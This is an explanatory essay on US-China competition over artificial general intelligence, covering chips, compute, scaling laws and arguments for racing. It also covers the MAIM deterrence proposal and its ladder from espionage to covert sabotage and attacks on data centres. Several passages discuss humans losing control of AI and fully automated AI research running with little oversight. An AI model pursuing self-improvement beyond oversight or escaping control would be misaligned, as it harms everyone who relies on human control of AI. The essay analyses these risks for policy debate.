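# State competition over artificial general intelligence: the military and economic stakes, and the spending on computing and electricity

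## What states are competing over, and who the competitors are

States, above all the United States and China, now compete over artificial intelligence (AI) because their governments regard it as a source of military and economic power. Private companies build most AI systems. Governments fund these companies, regulate them, buy from them and try to keep the best chips from rival states. Investment in the United States alone is estimated at $700 billion or more in 2026, much of it for data centres and the chips inside them.

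AI already has some military value. *The Great AI Game* (Späth, 2026), an analysis for the Austrian Institute for International Affairs, describes how American planners picked over 1,000 targets in Iran within 24 hours with help from the Pentagon's Maven Smart System, which combines Palantir's software with Anthropic's Claude model. But the larger hopes and fears concern far more capable systems, and people who talk of "winning" the contest for them often mean different things.

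### What there is to win

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that does most cognitive tasks at least as well as capable humans. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) uses a stricter standard, "the most competent humans". OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, defines AGI as autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. When it released its GPT-6 Astra model in September 2026, it announced that the model probably marks the onset of AGI by that definition, as Franzen (2026) reported in *'Welcome to the AGI era'*.

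Superintelligence (ASI) is AI far more capable than humans at almost all cognitive tasks. Rendall and colleagues suggest a gap like the one between people and frogs. The term has become ambiguous because President Trump dislikes the word "artificial" ("it means it's fake") and his administration uses "super intelligence", or "SI", for AI in general, so an American official who mentions SI may mean existing systems such as chatbots.

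Transformative AI is AI that changes the economy and society on the scale of the Industrial Revolution, whether or not it counts as AGI. In an intelligence explosion, AI systems do AI research that produces better AI systems, which do the next round of research faster, so capability grows at a rate human researchers could not match. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI experts, more than half of whom thought there was at least an even chance that technology would advance more than ten times faster within five years of AI outperforming humans at most tasks. Sceptics reply that even brilliant ideas have to go through procurement and production. A decisive strategic advantage is a lead large enough for one state to impose its will on all others, including those with nuclear weapons.

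Suppose an American company builds AGI in January and a Chinese company builds it in July. If the prize is AGI itself, the United States wins six months of cheap expert labour before China has it too. If the prize is transformative AI, the six-month gap hardly matters, and the winner is whichever country first gets the technology into its factories, hospitals and ministries, which could well be China. If AGI leads to an intelligence explosion, the American system may go through several generations in those six months, so that China's new AGI faces an American superintelligence. Even that gives the United States a decisive strategic advantage only if it can use the superintelligence to develop a way to overcome China's nuclear missiles before July, or before China reacts.

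### From chip to model

Späth and many others call the inputs to AI a "stack", meaning a set of layers in which each depends on the one below. One or two firms control several of these layers.

The supply chain for AI computing begins with chip design. AI needs processors that do enormous numbers of simple multiplications at once, along with fast memory to feed them. Nvidia, an American company, designs the leading processors, and Huawei designs China's main alternative. The second layer, manufacturing, requires factories that can print circuits a few billionths of a metre across, and it is the tightest bottleneck. ASML of the Netherlands is the only company that builds the machines for the most advanced chips, and TSMC in Taiwan makes most of those chips. SMIC, China's largest chipmaker, has to use older machines and many extra steps, which ruins more of its output. *Socialist Planning Beat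 the Tech Blockade* (Wilson, 2026), an openly partisan article, cites Financial Times figures showing that about one in five of the AI chips SMIC made for Huawei worked in 2024 and nearly two in five by February 2025, against an industry standard of about three in five.

States are also competing over data centres, buildings in which many thousands of chips work together as one machine, with cooling and very fast links between them. The United States has 5,427, ten times as many as any other country, according to Stanford University figures reported by the Vietnamese broadcaster VOV in *AI sẽ chốt ai thắng ai*. This number is a loose guide to computing power, because a modest server hall counts the same as a campus that draws a gigawatt, roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor. States are competing over electricity too. China generates about twice as much as the United States, but Qian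 argues in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that advanced chips and memory hold China back, and that spare power cannot replace them.

Training a model starts with pre-training, in which the model learns to predict text from a huge collection of it, and continues with post-training, in which the model practises tasks and its developers reward good results. Running the model for users is a separate, continuing cost. Qian cites estimates by the research firm SemiAnalysis that pre-training's share of the computing done by OpenAI and Anthropic fell from 67% in early 2024 to a projected 7% by late 2026, while post-training's share rose from about 5% to 55%.

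### Why more compute has meant better models

Compute is the processing capacity used to train and run AI, set by the number and quality of chips. During pre-training a model guesses the next fragment of text, measures its error and adjusts its internal numbers, the parameters, to guess better next time. More compute pays for more parameters and more text. Since about 2020 AI researchers have described the effect with "scaling laws", which in simple form look like this:

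error = floor + a × C^(−α)

C is compute, the floor is the error that no amount of training removes, and α is a small positive number. If α were 0.05, ten times the compute would cut the removable error by about 11%, and halving that error would take about a million times the compute. So improvement is predictable, but each further step takes a multiple of the compute used for the one before. Post-training and running models add to the demand for compute, since a model with more of it can practise more and work longer on a hard problem. Researchers also need chips to try out ideas.

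Because each step forward takes so much compute, a country could give up a large share of its compute and lose less ground than one might expect, as ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* points out. Followers also spend less than leaders because they can copy methods that others have proved, or use distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. The scaling laws are a pattern in past results and do not guarantee that lower error will keep turning into the skills that armies and firms want.

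### The security dilemma, with and without a finish line

A security dilemma arises when one state's steps to protect itself make others less secure, so that they respond in kind, even if neither side wants a fight. For example, Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports that the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips and servers on 16 November 2026. The same week, China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*. Such a rule looks like protection of a lead to Washington, but to Beijing it looks like an attempt to hold China down and a good reason to build chips at home.

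AI makes the dilemma harder to manage than missiles did. Rendall and colleagues note that AI is hard to count and that tests of its capabilities are imprecise, so two governments can look at the same evidence and disagree about who is stronger. A data centre used to answer a bank's customers can also be used to search for vulnerabilities in a foreign power grid, and nobody can tell from outside the building which use is under way.

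How states behave also depends on whether the race has a finish line. In the naval race between Britain and Germany before 1914, each new battleship shifted the balance a little, but none settled it. A state can live with second place in that kind of race, and can slow down when the cost gets too high. In a race with a finish line, the winner takes a lasting prize and the runner-up gets little. Both sides then have reason to cut corners as the finish nears, and the one behind has reason to stop the leader by force. States can't be sure beforehand which kind of race they are in. When the United States tested the first atomic bomb in 1945, it might have seemed to have won outright, but the Soviet Union tested its own four years later.

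The argument that the AI race has a finish line depends on an intelligence explosion that leads to a decisive strategic advantage. If either does not occur, AGI is a milestone in a race that continues. Rendall and colleagues add an outcome that older arms races lacked, in which humans lose control of the AI and no state wins.

### The competitors

The US government treats AI as a race and says the US is ahead. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* quotes Trump telling reporters in September, "We're leading by at least a year, maybe a year and a half." The ChinaTalk article puts China six to seven months behind, and 13 to 14 if Chinese companies could not follow the American lead. VOV reports Stanford figures that put the best American model only about 2.7% ahead of its Chinese rival in March 2026. A percentage on a test can't be converted into months, so these estimates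 conflict less than they seem to, but they vary enough for a politician to choose among them. Qian, a researcher at the institute GovAI, asked people in Washington how large a lead would be enough, and no one had a clear answer.

In public, Xi Jinping stresses that AI should stay "under human control", Business Today's *Trump Xi meet* reports. Rendall and colleagues judge that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence.

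The American companies that build frontier models, the most capable models at a given time, are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Elon Musk's xAI. Microsoft and Amazon supply much of the computing power, and Nvidia supplies the chips. In China, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba and Tencent build models, and Huawei and SMIC make hardware. The Chinese laboratories are much smaller. By Qian's account, DeepSeek had a twentieth as many staff as Anthropic at the end of 2025. Several Chinese laboratories publish open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run.

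Other states matter for what they sell, host or buy. The Netherlands has ASML, Taiwan has TSMC, South Korea makes most of the fast memory, and Japan supplies chipmaking materials and equipment. The United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia offer money, land and energy for data centres. Almost everyone else is a customer. Späth argues that these countries are in a different contest, because no state outside the United States and China can secure every layer of the AI stack. Since open-weight models tend to close the gap to the frontier within months, Späth thinks a customer can do well by choosing carefully whom to depend on. Russia has no company near the frontier, but AP's *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks* puts its stockpile at more than 5,000 warheads. The European Union is a large buyer and regulator of AI, and its strongest source of leverage is ASML.

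### Chronology, 2017 to 2026

- July 2017: China's State Council publishes a plan to make the country the world's leading centre of AI innovation by 2030.
- September 2017: Vladimir Putin tells Russian students that whoever leads in AI will become "ruler of the world".
- October 2022: The Biden administration restricts exports of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China.
- November 2022: OpenAI releases ChatGPT.
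- November 2024: The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, calls for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI.
- January 2025: DeepSeek releases R1, an open-weight model close to the American frontier.
- January 2025: Trump and OpenAI announce Stargate, a plan to invest $500 billion in American AI infrastructure.
- July 2025: The Trump administration publishes an AI Action Plan that makes technological leadership a matter of national security.
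- October 2025: Trump and Xi agree on a one-year trade truce in South Korea and put off new controls on rare earths and technology, as Euro2day's *Εμπορική εκεχειρία ενός έτους συμφώνησαν Τραμπ-Σι* reports.
- February 2026: The United States opens its air campaign against Iran with targets that Maven helped to select.
- May 2026: Trump and Xi meet in Beijing.
- 3 September 2026: OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra.
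- September 2026: Trump signs Executive Order 14434, which tells federal agencies to write "superintelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence" in communications without legal force.
- Late September 2026: After a summit in Washington, the two governments announce a channel for AI-related incidents.
- 16 November 2026: The US Commerce Department restricts remote access to advanced chips.
- 19 November 2026: Trump and Xi meet in Shenzhen and, according to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, agree to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI, as Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) reports.

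### How capable the models are now

In September, OpenAI reported in *GPT-6 Astra* that the model scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, and 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of ordinary work on a computer. Its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, was released on 17 November. It answered 62.5% of questions about real spreadsheets and reports correctly on all five attempts, according to company results in IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026). So a model that excels at mathematics is still not a dependable analyst. All these figures are OpenAI's own. The blogger thezvi, in *AI #197*, found the new model more intelligent than the last but less useful in many ways.

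Two other developments bear more directly on state power. GPT-6.2 Astra is the first public model that OpenAI rates "high" for AI self-improvement, meaning the ability to speed up the development of new AI, according to InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026). An intelligence explosion would require this ability, though the model falls well short of producing one. On 2 December, three American agencies, including the National Security Agency, announced that AI companies had made discoveries that affect the security of some encryption now in use. The agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat", according to *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026), and the experts consulted for *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026) knew of no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption.

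### Four views of what to do

People who accept most of these facts still disagree about what states should do. Some want their own country or its allies to reach AGI first, so that a rival does not gain the power it brings. Others would deter any bid for dominance by threatening to sabotage it, an idea best known as Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). A third group wants the leading states to agree to limit the most dangerous development and to check each other's compliance. Still others doubt that reaching AGI first matters very much and would rather put the money and effort into getting AI used across the economy and the armed forces.

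## The case for reaching AGI first

The case for reaching AGI first is mostly an American one, and it is mostly about China. The people who make it expect somebody to build a technology powerful enough to dominate the world, and they would rather it were the United States than the Chinese Communist Party. Spelled out, the argument has five premises:

1. AGI, or the superintelligence that follows it, would give its owner a decisive advantage over other states.
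2. It may come soon.
3. The rival will pursue it whatever one's own country does.
4. The world is better off if one's own country arrives first.
5. A lead buys time to make AI safe.

A person can believe that AGI is near and would be decisive, and still think racing is a mistake. The recommendation to race also depends on the claims about the rival, who should win, and what a lead is good for.

### Who makes the argument

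Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, gave the fullest version of the case for reaching AGI first in his 165-page essay *Situational Awareness*, published in June 2024. In the chapter *The Free World Must Prevail*, he compares the advantage superintelligence would give with the technology gap in the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and plenty of time to dig in, but a coalition with weapons 20 to 30 years ahead destroyed that army in a 100-hour ground war. The coalition lost 31 tanks, while Iraq lost at least 3,000. Aschenbrenner argues that billions of automated scientists could open a similar gap within one to three years, and might even find a way to destroy a rival's nuclear forces before the rival could use them. He tentatively put the arrival of AGI at around 2027.

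Aschenbrenner thought Chinese leaders had not yet recognized the importance of AGI, and that when they did they could "outbuild the US and steal the algorithms". He thinks the United States should plan for an all-out Chinese effort because counting on anything less would be reckless.

Five months later a version of the argument reached Congress. The first of the 32 recommendations in the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *2024 Report to Congress* was that Congress "establish and fund a Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. All 12 commissioners approved the report. It recommended that the government sign multiyear contracts with the leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and give the necessary goods a "DX rating", the military priority that puts an order ahead of all others. The AGI it described would "surpass the sharpest human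 minds at every task", which is close to what other people call superintelligence.

The text of the recommendation offers no evidence that China has such a program. On the day of publication, a freelance journalist called the evidence "threadbare" in *An influential congressional commission is calling for a militarized race*. Commissioner Michael Kuiken, who brought the idea to his colleagues, argued in Axios' *US China commission pushes race to AGI* (2025) that the United States should assume China could surprise it at any time. He said it should not wait for the intelligence agencies to discover that China was further ahead than they had thought.

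The Trump administration made winning the race its stated aim in July 2025. In the epigraph to the White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), Trump calls "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance" a national security imperative. The main text, quoted in Asia Times, makes the more commercial argument that the country with the largest AI ecosystem will set the world's standards and gain the economic and military benefits. The plan lists more than 90 federal actions, including cutting regulation, speeding up permits for data centres and power lines, exporting American AI to allies and enforcing chip controls against adversaries.

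*America's AI Action Plan* has wider aims than racing to AGI, though people often cite it as an endorsement of that race. Its official summary does not mention AGI. The summary calls for America to have the world's most powerful AI systems and also to lead in applying them, because growth comes from using a technology. A government could pursue nearly all of these aims without believing that AGI was close.

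Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has used the most urgent language of 2026. On 23 June he told the Economic Club of New York that the biggest risk in AI was China getting ahead, as Seth reported in *America’s ‘biggest risk’ on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says* (2026). At a Breitbart News event on 8 September he said, "There is no day after tomorrow if China wins at this." He suggested that even the large American defence budget would not help, according to The Straits Times' *US’ Bessent warns ‘nothing would matter’ if China wins the AI race*. He was speaking partly to Americans, many of whom object to data centres near their homes, and the administration wants them to see the buildings as a matter of national survival.

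### Speed, or a lead with safeguards

All these people want America to lead, but they disagree about how much to restrain AI. Trump mostly wants speed. At the summit of Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen on 19 November, he said, "We oppose any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle SI". According to the longest transcript, in The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026), he also called the technology "almost completely good" but with "some bad elements" that need careful management. In September he had agreed with Xi on a system for reporting AI incidents but said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

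Aschenbrenner wants a lead large enough that the leader can slow down. He would secure the laboratories against spies, and he can imagine using the lead to delay by six months in the middle of an intelligence explosion, or to give a large fraction of compute to safety research. He considers a safety treaty "fanciful" while the race is close, since either side could gain a decisive advantage by cheating for a few months. He thinks an alliance of democracies with a healthy lead is perhaps the only hope of getting through safely. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has also argued that democracies should reach AGI first, though he now calls for the industry to slow down.

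Bessent is somewhere in between. In May he told reporters that the administration was working on "the exact calculus between innovation and safety", according to IANS's *China trails US in AI race, says Bessent*, and in November he promised that American and Chinese officials would exchange methods for testing models before release. He sees the lead as a source of bargaining power. In June he argued that China was willing to discuss AI only because America was ahead, so America had to stay ahead, according to ifeng's *美财长大放厥词：AI的最大风险是中国超越美国* (2026). He said on CNBC that the aim of the bargaining was to write American practices and values into the rules and "roll those out to the world", as quoted in The Daily Signal's *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*.

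### Would the rival race anyway?

"We can't pause on AI. China won't pause," Bessent said, in remarks quoted in NDTV Profit's *'Iron Dome Wouldn't Matter If China Wins AI'*. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, set out the reasoning behind such statements as a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting and both end up worse off. They are philosophers who oppose racing, but they try to reconstruct the case for it fairly. With the United States and China as the players, and the American score first, their table looks like this:

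| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **US holds back** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **US races** | 4, 0 | 2, 2 |

Only the order of the numbers matters. If China holds back, the United States scores 4 by racing and 3 by holding back. If China races, the United States scores 2 by racing and 0 by holding back. Racing is better either way, and the same goes for China, so both race and score 2, when they could have scored 3 if both had held back. On these numbers, the case for racing doesn't depend on Bessent's claim about China, because the United States does better by racing even if China holds back.

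The claim becomes important once racing itself adds a danger, such as a higher chance of losing control of the AI. Suppose this danger takes 1.5 points from whoever races. Racing alone now brings 2.5 points, less than the 3 for mutual restraint, but racing against a racer brings 0.5, still more than the 0 for holding back while the other side races. Each side should now do whatever it expects the other to do. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that racing may be justified against an opponent who is certain to race. But they deny that China is certain to race, and add that American behaviour can influence whether it does.

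Opponents of a race have some evidence on their side. In Shenzhen, Xi called for the United States and China to coordinate on safety, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). That doesn't prove much, since the country in second place has an obvious interest in getting the leader to slow down. Victor Gao, vice-president of a Beijing think tank and not an official, responded to American talk of dominance by saying that China "will never allow any country in this world to achieve AI dominance", and gave this as the reason for China's own push to lead. Americans may conclude from this that China will race regardless, although Gao was describing a reaction to the United States.

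China's speed also depends partly on America's in a more practical way, because Chinese companies can learn from American work. On 8 September three American security agencies said that Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and other Chinese companies had extracted billions of tokens, the fragments of text that models process, from American frontier models. ChinaTalk estimates that China's lag would roughly double if it could not follow American work. Unless American laboratories keep their secrets much better, faster American progress will speed up China's as well.

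So "regardless" is too strong. Supporters of the race can still reply that the two possible mistakes are not equally bad. Racing when China was never going to race would expose the world to a needless risk, but holding back while China races in secret would leave America with the zero in the table. This is a fair reason to be cautious about Chinese intentions, but the Manhattan Project is an awkward model for it. America began the project largely because it feared a German bomb, and continued even though Allied investigators had learned by late 1944 that Germany was nowhere near one. A country that starts a program because of a rival may well continue it after learning that the rival isn't racing.

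### Better for whom?

When Axios asked Kuiken about the danger that humans could lose control of AGI, he said there were risks along the way but mainly answered, "I'll take American democracy over the Chinese government any day of the week." That is a good reason to prefer an American AGI to a Chinese one, but it doesn't address the loss of control. If nobody can control the system, it makes no difference which government paid for it.

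Aschenbrenner prefers that democracies reach AGI first because he doesn't know what the right values are, and so wants a society that can experiment and correct its errors. He argues that a dictator with superintelligence could put an end to both. Robot soldiers and police would obey only the dictator, near-perfect lie detection would find the disloyal, and the coups and uprisings that have brought down past dictators would no longer be possible.

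The same machinery would work for anyone in power, not only communists. Aschenbrenner writes that it will be difficult for "anyone" to resist the temptation, and he puts his hope in the wisdom of the framers of the American Constitution. But constitutional limits work partly because a president's orders pass through thousands of officers and officials who can refuse illegal ones. An army of obedient machines would remove that check. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum list misuse by whichever group or individual gains control of AGI as one catastrophic risk, and AGI escaping control as another.

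Proponents reply that the comparison still favours the United States, which starts with elections, independent courts and several competing AI companies. Most people outside the Chinese government would probably agree. But this is a reason to build protections against a takeover at home before AGI arrives, and the existing proposals tend to give the government more power instead. The Commission wants broad contracting powers for the executive branch. Aschenbrenner wants the government to take over the leading laboratories. Dubach says in *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* that this proposal depends on AI remaining controllable.

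"The world" also includes many people who live in neither the United States nor China. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum separate the claim that racing serves the racer's own interest from the claim that it is morally right. The moral claim requires that victory be much better for everyone. A Brazilian or an Indian might well prefer American dominance to Chinese dominance and still prefer that nobody dominate. Xi appeals to such people when he says that AI should not be "a solo performance by a single country". Supporters of the race have to answer that the only choice is who dominates, which depends on their first premise, that AGI will give someone the power to do so.

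### What a lead can buy

The claim that a lead improves safety is the most attractive part of the case because it offers something to people who fear AI more than they fear China. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum explain why supporters would not stop now to do the safety work. Findings about today's models may not hold for much more capable ones, which may also be able to do some of the research themselves. If so, six months of safety work close to AGI is worth more than six months now, and a country should hurry to that point and then stop.

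Take Aschenbrenner's six-month delay and try it with two different leads. If the rival keeps working at its usual speed, the calculation is simply

lead afterwards = lead before − length of pause

A country with a 12-month lead can pause for six months of safety work and still be six months ahead. If its lead is only four months, the same pause leaves it two months behind, and the rival, which skipped the safety work, enters the intelligence explosion first. The country could instead pause for two months and keep a two-month lead, but it would then have done only a third of the safety work it thought necessary.

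If the rival depends on copying, it may slow down during the pause because the leader produces nothing new to copy. If it moves at half speed, a six-month pause shortens the lead by only three months, so a 12-month lead falls to nine months and a four-month lead to one. But if spies copy the trained model the day before the pause begins, even a 12-month lead disappears, which is why Aschenbrenner cares so much about security. Dubach finds that Aschenbrenner's forecasts about computing and energy have held up better than those about politics, and that commercial deals and looser export controls have replaced the tight security Aschenbrenner expected.

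The leader also has to know how long its lead is. After a six-month pause, America would be a year ahead if Trump's higher estimate of 18 months is right, but roughly level with China if ChinaTalk's estimate of six or seven months is. Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* puts the gap at "several months or more", which is consistent with both. These estimates are for models that people outside the companies can test, which excludes the ones that either side is keeping private.

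Kuiken's advice makes this worse. If the United States should always assume that China may be further along than anyone thinks, it can never safely use any lead to slow down. By the arithmetic above, the lead that Trump claims is easily long enough for a six-month pause, yet he treats it as a reason to avoid guardrails. Aschenbrenner could say that the moment to pause hasn't come yet, but neither the Commission's recommendation nor the official summary of the Action Plan names a point at which the country would slow down. A government that has told voters for years that nothing matters if China wins will find it hard to announce such a point.

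### Racing and the rules

Safety rules may not last until the leader is far enough ahead to stop. Abiri (2025) argues in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* that governments are giving up oversight because they believe it will help them win, and that when they all do so, none gains much and all are less safe. In February 2025, for example, Vice President Vance told the Paris AI summit that "excessive regulation" could kill the industry just as it was taking off. That May, the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI, though it never became law. The ban's supporters warned that America would otherwise lose to China.

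Abiri, a law professor, says that giving up rules makes sense only if three things are true: the speed gained produces a lasting lead, regulation slows companies down, and the lead brings more security than the rules would have. He disputes all three. The performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from 9% to 2% in 13 months, he notes, so a country would be giving up permanent protections for an advantage that lasts months. Clear rules can help companies, which then know what they will be liable for. And an unregulated race, he argues, would first make cyberattacks and disinformation easier, then biological weapons, and would finally lead states to deploy AGI they can't control.

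His point about the lead is strong but not conclusive. The Stanford figure for March 2026, about 2.7%, suggests that the gap has stopped closing since then, if the two numbers are comparable. Aschenbrenner would also say that leads disappear quickly because the laboratories leak, and that even a few months could be decisive in an intelligence explosion. Abiri acknowledges that much of the research on whether regulation slows companies down concerns environmental rules. Supporters of the race think that an AI laboratory may not be able to recover from a six-month delay, as a carmaker can when an emissions standard holds it up. The effect surely depends on the rule. Testing a model for help with biological weapons takes far less time than getting a licence for every large training run, and the Action Plan itself calls for investment in evaluations and in methods of controlling AI.

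Abiri's objection is strongest against the plan to race now and use the lead for safety work later. Suppose a laboratory gets three months ahead by skipping three months of safety tests, then pauses for three months to do them. The pause uses up the lead, and the laboratory now has a more capable and possibly more dangerous system. The safety argument for racing therefore needs a lead that comes from something other than skipped tests, such as better chips, better researchers or better-kept secrets.

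### If the rival does not wait

All of this assumes that the country in second place does not respond. If Chinese leaders believe what Bessent and Aschenbrenner believe, they should regard an American AGI much as Bessent regards a Chinese one. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that this gives a state reason to start a war before its adversary reaches AGI. China also has ways to resist short of war. Gao threatened to use China's control of rare earths, the metals that go into magnets and electronics, and in June Beijing put the American producers MP Materials and USA Rare Earth on its export-control list.

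Aschenbrenner acknowledges this danger, writing that the incentives for first strikes will be "tremendous", at least at the beginning. He proposes that the United States offer China a deal once it is clear that the United States will win. The United States would promise not to interfere in Chinese affairs and would share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence, and China would accept limits on dangerous uses. He expects China to agree because it would know it couldn't win, which would spare the United States a desperate attack.

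The deal faces a commitment problem, because a state that is growing stronger cannot credibly promise not to use its future strength. By Aschenbrenner's account, the United States would soon be able to break its promise without consequences. It could make the promise more believable by letting Chinese inspectors into its data centres or by sharing the technology before it was finished, but either step would give up part of its lead. The safety pause has a similar problem. It would reassure China only if China could see it, and China would then know that it had six months to catch up or attack.

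## The case for deterring any bid for dominance

Aschenbrenner hopes that a generous deal will stop the country in second place from attacking. Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) is based on the opposite expectation, that a threatened country will attack. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes it as a form of deterrence in which states sabotage any rival's aggressive bid for sole dominance through AI. If every state expects the sabotage, none should make the bid. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang ran the data company Scale AI when the paper came out.

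The idea of threatening data centres predates MAIM. In 2023 Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) called for an international halt to frontier AI development and said participating countries should be willing to bomb a "rogue datacenter", as MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) notes. He wanted air strikes to enforce an international agreement, whereas MAIM can begin without one.

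### Why a rival would not wait

Suppose Chinese intelligence learns that an American project is close to superintelligence. The system may let the Americans dominate China if they keep control of it, or endanger everyone, including China, if they don't. Beijing can't accept either outcome, so it will try to disable the project before it finishes, and Washington would do the same to a Chinese project. American promises of good behaviour wouldn't help much, because of the commitment problem that also affects Aschenbrenner's deal.

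In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) rest their argument mainly on an "intelligence recursion", meaning AI research that AI systems carry out with no human researchers involved. This could set off an intelligence explosion and make even a short initial lead decisive. Humans would also have the least oversight at this stage, so even the racing country's allies would have reason to worry.

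In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney doubt that superintelligence would bring domination. They argue that capabilities may never jump suddenly, that China could probably steal an American model, and that a nuclear power could protect enough of its weapons to remain dangerous. A defender of MAIM who replied beneath their article accepted much of this, arguing that two countries have little reason to attack each other if the gap between them is sure to stay small, and that stealing the leader's model counts as a kind of sabotage because it closes the gap. The two sides disagree mainly about whether a few months' lead can turn into overwhelming power.

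They also disagree about whether governments would notice. Wildeford and Delaney think leaders would have to be very confident about an unfamiliar danger before risking war over it. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that spying on foreign laboratories and preparing cyberattacks against their data centres are routine work for intelligence agencies and cyber commands, which don't need a theory of superintelligence to begin. That seems right about the preparations, but it doesn't show that a president would order an attack.

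### The steps from espionage to war

Hendrycks and colleagues arrange the possible responses on an escalation ladder, with the mildest at the bottom:

1. Espionage, to find out what the rival is building.
2. Covert sabotage, which spoils a training run without revealing who did it.
3. Open cyberattacks on data centres or the systems that support them.
4. Physical attacks on data centres.
5. Wider hostilities, including threats against things that have nothing to do with AI.

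Escalating in steps gives the other side a chance to back down before the attacker uses explosives. It also suits an attacker who doesn't know what will work, since the attacker can try the gentler methods first and see whether the project slows.

Several further measures are meant to keep this standoff from turning into a war. Governments would tell each other which projects they regard as intolerable and how they would respond, and would leave ordinary commercial AI alone. They would put the largest data centres away from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people. They would avoid protecting their projects so heavily that a rival suspected they were preparing a bid for dominance. In time they would accept inspections, perhaps by AI systems so that foreign officials learned fewer secrets.

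Wildeford and Delaney complain that the paper does not make clear whether it predicts this standoff or recommends it. A commenter replying to them concedes the point and says the paper does both. In the commenter's reading, large AI projects happen to be vulnerable today, and governments should work to keep them vulnerable.

### A different threat from the nuclear one

The name MAIM echoes mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff in which each side can absorb an attack and still destroy the attacker. Under that arrangement, a state can own thousands of warheads and face retaliation only if it attacks. Under MAIM, states threaten a rival for what it is building, before it has harmed anyone. Hendrycks and Khoja acknowledge this difference and compare MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme.

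Any deterrent threat has to meet roughly the same conditions, whatever it is meant to prevent:

| Condition | Nuclear deterrence | MAIM |
|---|---|---|
| A recognisable red line | A nuclear attack | Fully automated AI research, which laboratories approach by degrees |
| Detection in time | Sensors pick up the missiles in flight | Spies or inspectors judge what a rival's AI can do |
| A response that works | Enough weapons survive to destroy the attacker | Sabotage may only delay the project |
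| Limited escalation | Fear of destruction discourages the first attack | The threat itself requires someone to attack first |
| A reward for restraint | A state that holds back keeps its weapons and its security | A state that stops has to trust that its rival stopped too |

Hendrycks and Khoja object to critics who fault MAIM for differing from mutual assured destruction. They argue that because MAIM doesn't rely on retaliation, it doesn't matter whether a state's weapons would survive a first strike or whether the victim of sabotage can identify who was responsible. They are right that sabotage can ruin a training run even if the victim never learns who did it. But they also want early acts of sabotage to warn a state that it has crossed a line, and a warning is hard to interpret when its source is unknown. The victim might blame the wrong country or mistake the sabotage for an error by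 its own engineers.

### Where is the line?

Hendrycks's example of a red line is thousands of AI systems doing fully automated AI research. But laboratories approach that point gradually. AI writes some of the code, then most of it, then designs some of the experiments, and at each stage the company can truthfully say that humans are still in charge. Wildeford and Delaney call this the "salami slicing problem". OpenAI has already rated GPT-6.2 Astra "high" for AI self-improvement, and no state has launched an attack in response.

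In a MIRI analysis, David Abecassis argues that the line also comes too late. By the time a fleet of automated researchers is at work, the rival may have very little time left to respond. Drawing the line earlier, at the abilities such a fleet would need, doesn't solve the problem, because a model that is better at programming in general is usually better at AI research too. Developers also can't reliably predict what a new model will be able to do, and they often make it much more capable after the main training is over.

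Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a deterrent can work without a precise line. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, without saying how destructive, and no rival has tested the threat by taking down the American power grid. Laws influence behaviour even though they use vague words like "reasonable". Hendrycks and Khoja agree that "AGI" would be too vague a trigger, but say governments could start with a rough line and clarify it by talking to each other.

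This is a good answer to the claim that a line must be exact, but the power grid is an easy case because everybody would know within minutes if it went down. By contrast, a government could cross the line into automated research and sincerely deny it, and its own officials might disagree about whether it had.

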